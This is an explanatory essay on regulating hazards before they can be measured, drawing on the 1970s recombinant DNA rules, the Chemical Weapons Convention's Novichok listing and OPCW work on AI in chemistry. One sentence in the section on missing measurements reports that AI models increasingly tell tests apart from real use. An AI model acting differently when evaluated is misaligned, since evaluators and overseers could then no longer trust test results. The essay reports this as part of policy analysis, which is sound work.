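# Governing hazards from capabilities that do not exist yet

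## Why some hazards need rules before they can be measured

Regulators usually base safety rules on evidence of harm. Investigators study crashes, drug companies run trials, and toxicologists give animals rising doses of a chemical. Agencies use the results to estimate how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. A hazard is a possible source of serious harm, whether or not anyone knows how likely the harm is. A capability is something that a technology, or a person using it, can do. Some hazards would come from capabilities that nobody has yet, so agencies have no evidence of harm from which to make these estimates. Governments, scientists and companies have still written rules for such hazards, some of them decades ago.

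The ordinary way to assess a hazard depends on evidence that is missing when the capability does not exist yet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, follows four steps that the National Academy of Sciences set out in 1983. Assessors first find out whether a chemical can cause an effect such as cancer or birth defects. They then work out how the likelihood and severity of the effect change with the dose, which is called the dose-response relationship. Next, they measure or estimate how much of the chemical people are exposed to, how often and for how long. Finally, they combine the results and state their assumptions. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

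A mirror bacterium would be a cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has made one. The EPA's method is somewhat forward-looking, since its exposure step covers chemicals that no company has released, but an assessor has no mirror cell to test on mice and no exposed workers to follow. Biologists can still reason from mechanisms about how such a cell might fare in soil or blood, but that reasoning doesn't produce a dose-response curve.

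Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators have handled new technologies rather well when they cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists know how to track. Fights over regulation were slow and bitter when the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, by then in wide use, destroy stratospheric ozone.

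### Four ways a measurement can be missing

In the simplest case, the capability does not exist yet. Mirror bacteria are one example, and a nerve agent that no chemist has synthesised is another. A regulator can study the steps still needed to develop the capability and who could take them, but cannot examine the finished product.

In another situation, the capability may already be present, but no available test can settle whether it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, describes how several AI companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could provide such help, but they considered the doubt sufficient reason to add further safeguards to the models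 they released. Better tests may narrow such doubts, but the same report finds that scores on pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model does in the world, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Sometimes a hazard could be tested directly, but the test itself would be dangerous. Parson cites "gain-of-function" experiments, in which virologists try to make a highly lethal influenza virus pass between mammals. The surest way to learn whether the virus can acquire that ability is to try to produce it. He also describes the worry that collisions of heavy nuclei in new particle accelerators might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Experts disagreed about whether the worry deserved any attention, and comparisons with better-known processes put only a weak upper limit on the probability. The physicists went ahead and nothing happened. As Parson says,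 this could reflect sound risk assessment or luck, and we can't tell which from the outcome. Testing AI models involves some of the same difficulty. A complete test of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon would end with the novice having made one, so evaluators test parts of the task instead.

In the remaining situation, regulators can measure only a proxy, something observable now that stands in for the capability. For AI models, the usual proxy is the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate that figure before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls such thresholds often imperfect but necessary. It advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as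 update the number. This is good advice because developers now get much of their improvement from techniques they apply after the initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a threshold based on training compute can miss a model that gained its abilities later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about those effects, present or future, and can change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later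 they know more about the effects, but, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that have grown up around it.

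Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought trying to predict better was hopeless. If such a decision is wrong, people can find the mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He also recommended keeping several technical options open so that a society does not depend on one. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly quote the dilemma but neglect these remedies.

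Croy raises a strong objection to the remedy. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy's own answer is that foresight is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, and most technologies fall somewhere in between.

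Learning from mistakes is a less reliable remedy for some of these hazards, because it depends on the first mistake being small. The escape of a self-replicating organism might not be, and developers can't recall an AI model once they have published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run). But the dilemma is less severe than its bleakest wording suggests. Parson observes that industrial societies have brought many technological risks under control, and that strong means of control can partly make up for poor knowledge. His examples are nuclear power stations and airliners. A few competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection without fully understanding every way the system might fail.

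### Acting too early and acting too late

When so little is known about a hazard, regulators can act too early or too late. If they act too early, they may restrict something that would have proved harmless, or write a clumsy rule because nobody yet understands what they are regulating. People then lose benefits, effort is wasted, and sometimes a bad rule is hard to get rid of. If regulators act too late, people suffer harm that a rule could have prevented, and some of that harm may be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change fast and evidence about their effects arrives slowly.

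The best-known attempt to find out how often each error has happened is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case histories. In one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four were false alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation: the 1976 swine flu response in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. Most of the others turned out to be real risks, open questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where one risk was traded for another. The four mistakes mainly cost money, though the swine flu measures also led to some deaths.

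Cases of late action are grimmer. Experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the US and Europe. In Japan, doctors identified Minamata disease in 1956 and investigators traced it to a factory's effluent, but the factory kept using the process that released methylmercury until 1968. By 2011, officials had recognised 2,273 patients.

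These numbers should carry less weight than they often do. A critical article on the Cambridge Network website objects that Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and they were highly confident that the risk was low, so a scare that science has not yet settled can never count against precaution. That seems fair. A deeper problem is that lead and methylmercury already existed, and the agency itself concluded that there was more than enough evidence to act sooner. Those cases show the harm of ignoring evidence, but they are little help in estimating how often a warning will prove false when the capability does not exist and the evidence can't be obtained.

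The precautionary principle is the usual legal answer to uncertainty. The moderate version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The main objection to these, made in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that every course of action carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) replies that shifting the burden is useful in practice because it makes firms research the dangers of what they sell. That reply works best for products a firm can test. Where no test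 exists, nobody can meet the burden, and the strong principle becomes a ban.

### Lead time and four kinds of rule

Whether a rule comes early or late depends on lead time, which is the time between a warning and the moment when harm becomes possible. In that time, somebody must notice the warning and persuade others that it matters, and then a government or company must adopt a response and get it working. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the warning comes six months before harm becomes possible, the safeguard will be late even if the warning was clear.

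People can do some of this work beforehand by writing the rule, building the safeguards, and agreeing on a trigger, which is the observation or judgement that puts the rule into effect. Any choice of trigger risks the same two errors. A faint early sign leaves more lead time but produces more false alarms, while a firm demonstration of the capability produces few false alarms but may leave no time to act.

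Governments, scientists and companies have tried four kinds of rules, which deal with lead time differently. A ban by purpose needs no advance warning, because it forbids people to make or hold anything for a stated purpose and so can cover a weapon that nobody has invented. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. The weakness of such a ban is that an inspector has to judge what someone intends when the same substance or skill could also serve a peaceful purpose.

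Horizon scanning is the organised review of new science to spot developments that may later need rules. It doesn't restrict anything, but it can give earlier warning, which helps only if somebody with authority acts on what the reviewers find.

With a capability threshold, a developer or legislator names a level of capability in advance and prepares the safeguards that must be in place when a system reaches it, such as filters against misuse, limits on access or protection against theft. A promise of this form is called an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are their written policies for managing severe risks. The main attraction of a threshold is that it does not restrict ordinary work until the danger is near, but it depends heavily on the test that detects the crossing. If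 the test is inconclusive, the developer has to decide whether doubt alone should trigger the safeguards.

The last kind of rule is a halt at an earlier research step, before anyone reaches the capability. It provides the most lead time but also sacrifices the most, since the blocked research may have had good uses. Parson thinks control is unusually strong at this stage because public agencies fund much of the work and can attach conditions, and the researchers often form a small community whose members know one another. That advantage shrinks as tools get cheaper. Writing around 2016, he noted that hobbyists could already buy a gene-editing kit for about $200, and a funding agency has no control over people it doesn't fund. Molecular biologists in the early 1970s were in a better position because they had only a small, closely connected group of researchers to persuade when the technique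 for joining DNA from different organisms was new.

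## How recombinant DNA was regulated before its dangers were measured

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. Biologists first reported making it in 1972. Talbot describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A researcher takes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, out of a bacterium and cuts the loop open with an enzyme. The cut loop takes up a piece of DNA from another species, such as a fly or a frog. The researcher puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. That piece is usually one gene or less, and the bacterium already has thousands of genes.

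In the early 1970s nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying recombinant DNA could be dangerous. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. A gene for a toxin might spread that way. Biologists had hardly any data on whether this would happen, and they based their first rules only on how it could happen.

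### The pause of 1974

The first objection came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned him to ask why, since the virus could make hamster cells grow out of control and might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg at first dismissed the worry, then talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that researchers had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The conference chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

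In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile work.

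Scientists everywhere kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. But Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, reported that some Europeans suspected the Americans of taking the first interesting results and then keeping others out (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). The moratorium is the obvious precedent for the recent call to halt mirror-life research.

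### What the Asilomar conference decided

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set the governing rule that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and classed experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk. Minimal-risk work required only good habits, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work had to be done behind airlocks, in rooms at lower pressure than the rest of the building, and researchers had to shower on the way out.

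The more original idea was biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that could not move to other hosts, so that the recombinant DNA would not spread even if the walls and filters failed.

Researchers were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. The organisers admitted that estimating risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and expected experiments to move up or down the scale as researchers gained experience.

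### One experiment under the 1976 guidelines

The NIH advisory committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference, and the NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, the NIH (1976) acknowledged that the guidelines were stricter than the conference's recommendations. Anyone doing this work with NIH money had to comply. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules, but they were voluntary for companies.

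The NIH gave every permitted experiment two ratings, as Singer explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The physical rating ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain or its plasmid further, for example by making the bacterium depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would hardly ever survive outside. EK3 also required tests in animals.

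A researcher in 1976 who wanted to isolate a chicken gene would start by breaking up all the bird's DNA and putting the mixed fragments into bacteria, without knowing what most of them did. For bird DNA, this "shotgun" experiment required a laboratory with air flowing inward (P3) and a weakened bacterial strain that the NIH had certified (EK2). Once she had found the bacteria carrying her gene, studied them closely and gathered enough evidence that they had no harmful genes, she could continue at P2 and EK1. If she had instead purified the gene to 99% before inserting it, and could show that it was harmless, she could have started one step lower on either the P or the EK scale.

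A researcher cloning monkey DNA needed either P4 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice she needed one of the few P4 laboratories. The NIH prohibited cloning the gene for botulinum toxin and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment.

The NIH based these ratings on the source of the DNA, as a proxy for danger, rather than on measured rates of harm. Prim​ate DNA ranked highest because primate genes might work in the human body and primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Singer called the hazards conjectural and speculative, and said this was why the NIH set containment high and meant to lower it only on substantial evidence.

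### Testing the conjecture

Early in 1976, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists, decided to test for the hazard directly. Its advisory committee chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals and doesn't appear to infect people. The choice was sensible because putting tumour-virus DNA into bacteria was one of the experiments biologists had stopped in 1974, and with polyoma they could watch for infection in mice, the natural host, at little risk to themselves.

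The committee planned to attach polyoma DNA to a plasmid, put it into *E. coli* and test whether it could cause disease in mice. The work took two years, needed the British regulator's approval and involved the government's microbiological laboratory at Porton Down. In February 1980 the committee discussed results from experiments that exposed cultured mouse cells either to recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA or to the viral DNA alone. All the recombinants were less infective than the viral DNA alone, most of them significantly.

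Splicing had made this virus's DNA less dangerous, but the finding covers only one virus in the cells of one animal. It can't show that toxin genes or drug-resistance genes are safe to move, or how a hardier bacterium than K-12 would fare outside the laboratory. Cassata and de Chadarevian also found that the committee hoped from the start that the experiments would help to ease the rules. Its minutes from February 1976, before it had any results, describe the NIH guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". That hope is a reason to examine the design closely, but not to dismiss the result, since the cells could have become infected, contrary to what the committee wanted.

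### How the NIH loosened the rules

The biggest relaxation came before those results. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In January 1978 virologists from the United States and Europe met at Ascot, England, and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. The NIH wrote most of the Ascot recommendations into its revised guidelines of December 1978, which generally lowered containment requirements, exempted the safest experiments entirely and set up a procedure for further changes.

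*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH later relaxed its rules. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. That year David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982, and the rules stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

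Talbot says that risk-assessment experiments provided part of the scientific support for these changes. The order of events suggests that, at least in 1978, the judgement of infectious-disease experts and several years of work without known harm mattered more, as did competition with European laboratories. In 1977 EMBO's committee and a French commission approved an experiment with virus DNA at P3 that an American could have done only at P4. EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, argued for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the American guidelines barred.

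### Sensible caution or a costly mistake?

Defenders of the guidelines can say that the system worked as its designers intended. The NIH began with strict rules because it knew little, let most of the research continue, and loosened the rules as it learned more.

Critics can point to the cost. In 1975 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg planned to spend about 5 million marks (then around $2 million) on a building for this work, and almost half that amount each year to run it. Builders finished it in November 1977, but by November 1980 no scientist had asked to use it at P4. Researchers did crowd in to work at P3, so the money was not entirely wasted. Critics can also point to lost time. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would mean fewer grants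 and slower progress against cancer. Berg himself turned against regulation by statute, telling a senator in a letter that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any federal, state or local law on the research (Berg, 1979).

The lack of accidents in the 1970s doesn't settle the argument, because researchers were working under containment. The years after the exemption are more informative. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. So the critics are probably right that the danger didn't exist for K-12. But nobody could have shown that in 1974, and the NIH could correct its rules easily, much as Collingridge recommended. After 1978 it revised them about every three months, with a public notice, a committee vote and an official's decision.

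An act of Congress would have been much harder to loosen. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, and some proposals would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until a risk assessment was complete. None of the bills reached the floor of either house.

### What the scientists left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept the discussion to laboratory safety. Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address that use. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that some participants saw the matter as a question of free inquiry. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA before the conference met.

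The argument for leaving weapons aside was that a treaty already covered them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference, and a US arms control official told Baltimore that it covered new kinds of biological weapon. The NIH committee relied on the same argument in June 1982, when it declined to add a weapons clause to the guidelines. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare the two events, noting that individual scientists organised the conference and states organised the treaty. This division of labour was reasonable on paper, but it did not stop the Soviet programme, and containment built to prevent accidents does not protect against someone who means to release the organism.

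The public also had worries that the Asilomar agenda didn't cover. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that many people saw gene splicing as the start of engineering human beings, which had been a subject of popular hopes and fears since the 1960s. Few people with such concerns had a say at Asilomar. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a group that included opponents of genetic engineering, sent a document but no representatives.

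Outsiders had more influence after Asilomar. The NIH consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before it issued the guidelines, and from 1978 at least 6 of its committee's 25 voting members had to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or public health. The best test of whether outsiders would have set different rules came in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board, whose members included a nurse, a community worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. A broader meeting at Asilomar might therefore have ended with much the same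 laboratory rules. But the Cambridge board was judging research at two universities, and its recommendations did little to address fears about where genetic engineering might lead.

### From P levels to biosafety levels

The four physical levels outlasted the dispute. They drew on equipment and habits that microbiologists had long used with dangerous germs. In 1984 the US Centers for Disease Control and the NIH published a manual setting out four biosafety levels for work with known pathogens. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for the deadliest, such as Ebola virus, which researchers handle in airtight cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The NIH later renamed its P levels to match, and *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes the NIH guidelines as still the benchmark for biosafety.

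A laboratory choosing a biosafety level today usually knows what its organism does to people. The NIH lacked that knowledge when it rated the chicken experiment in 1976, and AI developers were in a similar position in 2023, when Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety scale.

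## How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers agents not yet made

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states, is the treaty that deals most directly with poisons not yet invented. Its negotiators knew that if they banned only a list of poisons, a government could get round the ban by inventing a new one. So they banned any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and added lists of known chemicals to guide inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

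### The ban by purpose

Article II of the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily through its action on life processes. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control.

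A waterworks, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The same gas becomes a chemical weapon once a soldier puts it in a bomb, even though chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty's wording on type and quantity gives inspectors something they can measure, since they can't observe intent directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a large stock would be inconsistent with that purpose.

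*Looking ahead* (2024), an essay on the treaty's inspections, names the general purpose criterion among the main reasons the treaty has stayed strong. The criterion makes a new chemical weapon illegal, but whether anyone would notice the weapon depends much more on the treaty's lists of chemicals.

### What the schedules add

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have made as weapons and close relatives of those chemicals, all with few peaceful uses. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors and that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit them.

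Governments also have to declare plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, generally those making more than 200 tonnes a year. In 2025 inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were to these other chemical plants, 11 to Schedule 1 sites, 49 to Schedule 2 sites and 10 to Schedule 3 sites. Inspectors therefore see a good deal of unlisted chemistry, but only on an industrial scale.

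### A new agent under both sets of rules

If a chemist in a government laboratory makes a new nerve agent from precursors that are not on any schedule, and her superiors want it as a weapon, her country has already broken the treaty. The ban covers development as well as production, stockpiling and use, and it applies without anyone having to name the agent, measure its toxicity or hold a vote.

But no rule requires anyone to declare an unlisted agent, and the chemist's laboratory is too small to count as a large chemical plant. The firms that sell her the precursors have nothing to report to the OPCW. Listing an agent makes cheating harder, even for a government that would hide it anyway, because honest suppliers have to account for listed precursors and the treaty restricts trade in them. It also makes a breach easier to prove. If inspectors find an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 agent,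 the government has broken the rules whatever it says the stock was for. If the agent is unlisted, the government can say that the chemist was working on a pesticide, and its accusers have to argue about her purpose.

Another member state with suspicions about the laboratory could ask for an explanation or demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. No state demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

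A member state has to propose the agent for listing. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, then has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation, and if it recommends approval, members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, so an unopposed proposal takes about 14 months. A single objection sends the matter to the yearly conference of all members.

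### The Novichok agents

The Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in secret in the 1970s. In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, and his colleague Lev Fedorov described it in a Moscow newspaper. The same month, negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. States signed it four months later with no Novichok agent on its schedules. Mirzayanov published a book with more detail in 2008. In their report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

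On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok agent. Both survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after contact with the agent in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichoks to the schedules. Russia objected and made its own proposal. On 27 November 2019, the conference accepted revised versions of both, the first additions to the schedules since they were written. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

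| Event | Date | Time until the decision to list | Time until the listing took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet chemists begin the work | 1970s | about 40 to 50 years | about 40 to 50 years |
| Mirzayanov and Fedorov publish their article | September 1992 | 27 years 2 months | 27 years 9 months |
| The treaty takes effect | April 1997 | 22 years 7 months | 23 years 1 month |
| The Salisbury attack | March 2018 | 1 year 9 months | 2 years 3 months |

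The ban by purpose had covered the Novichoks since 1997, so the states at the 2019 conference closed a gap in monitoring without changing what was illegal. That gap had been public knowledge for 27 years, and they closed it within two years of an attack. The timing strongly suggests that member states reacted much more to the attack than to the warning.

States had a respectable reason to hesitate, since an entry in the schedules tells other would-be makers what to look for. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) notes that scientists have published more about the chemicals since states listed them, and suggests a workshop to gather current knowledge. But anyone could buy Mirzayanov's book after 2008, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the last ten years of the delay.

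The new entries cover families of chemicals as well as single ones, but they soon proved too narrow. In August 2020, less than three months after the entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules.

Navalny recovered, and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that their own investigations had found that he was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that was first found in a frog and is also missing from the schedules. In response, the Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm someone through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory (OPCW). He made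 no finding about what had happened to Navalny. He could answer the legal question in a few lines because the ban by purpose doesn't depend on the schedules.

### The 2021 decision on law enforcement

The Convention bans chemicals by purpose, so its strength depends on which purposes it permits. The most disputed of these was law enforcement, which negotiators had allowed mainly so that police could go on using tear gas. Some governments also became interested in using chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong sedatives, to knock people out. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such chemicals into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol.

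For years members disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this. In December 2021 the conference decided that using such chemicals as an aerosol doesn't count as law enforcement under the treaty. The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia against and 33 abstentions.

The decision settled how the member states read an exception, without adding any chemical to the schedules or amending the treaty. Because it refers to an effect on the body and a way of spreading the chemical, it also applies to sedatives that nobody has made yet. That makes it better suited to new agents than the Novichok listing. However, it came 19 years after the theatre siege, and ten states voted against it, which makes it a weaker sign of agreement than the consensus of 2019.

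### The Scientific Advisory Board

The OPCW has a standing body for horizon scanning, the Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General appoints its 25 members, who are scientists from member states. They keep their regular jobs and don't speak for their governments. When a subject needs more expertise than the board has, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group that includes outside experts. Recent groups have studied toxins from living things, chemical forensics and AI. Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention would like a similar board for biology.

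The board reports to the Director-General, who writes a response. The OPCW (2025) issued his response to the April 2025 session that June, to help member states in their discussions. The board can't add a chemical to a schedule, order an inspection or instruct a government. As *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024) explains, acting on any advice is up to the OPCW and its members, and their decisions are never purely technical.

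The board followed AI for more than a decade before it had a working group on the subject. In 2012 it noted that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. In its report for the 2018 review conference, it devoted a section to AI and large datasets and recommended that the OPCW keep assessing them.

In March 2022, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, described using a commercial drug-discovery model to search for harmful molecules. The model produced tens of thousands of candidates that it predicted would be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them, and the study didn't show that AI lets people build new chemical weapons. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and turning a toxic molecule into a weapon also requires making it, keeping it stable and delivering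 it. But the study did show how poorly a list of chemicals copes with this sort of search. The ban by purpose covers any of these candidates that someone makes as a weapon, whereas states took 27 years to list the Novichoks after a newspaper reported on them.

### The 2026 report on AI

The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022 and later recommended a working group. The group started in January 2025 with a one-year mandate and had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. The Director-General asked them to work out how AI affects the treaty's purpose and what risks and opportunities it brings.

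The full group met three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. It heard 26 presentations, 13 of them from invited experts. Four subgroups covered planning and automating chemical synthesis, handling data, predicting the properties of chemicals, and training inspectors. All the members then had to agree on the findings. The group reviewed existing research and expert opinion, and didn't test any AI model for dangerous abilities.

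The group published its conclusions in March as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its most important finding for agents not yet made is that current controls under the schedules don't cover thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons that might be as deadly. AI can help someone search among them. The group proposed that the OPCW use the same kind of tool to find the worst gaps first, including ways of making known agents from unlisted precursors.

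They also thought that AI could weaken an older protection, the practical skill needed to make a chemical weapon. People have always had to acquire that skill through laboratory work. Software that plans a synthesis and laboratories that customers operate over the internet could reduce the need for it. Inspectors and police who look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of what was going on.

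It was less clear how soon this danger might arise. In April 2025 the group's chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, told the board that a language model can propose a way to make a chemical and automated equipment can then produce it, without human intervention (OPCW). But by September, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), members of the subgroup on automation had agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still takes a good deal of human expertise, which limits the immediate risk of misuse. Both statements can be true if automation works well for ordinary chemicals and badly for toxic ones. The subgroup was assessing laboratories as they were in 2025, however, and its members asked for continued vigilance.

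The group made 16 recommendations, under five headings:

- Two are about monitoring AI and automated laboratories.
- Four concern outreach, such as keeping a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software and drawing up warning signs of misuse for national authorities.
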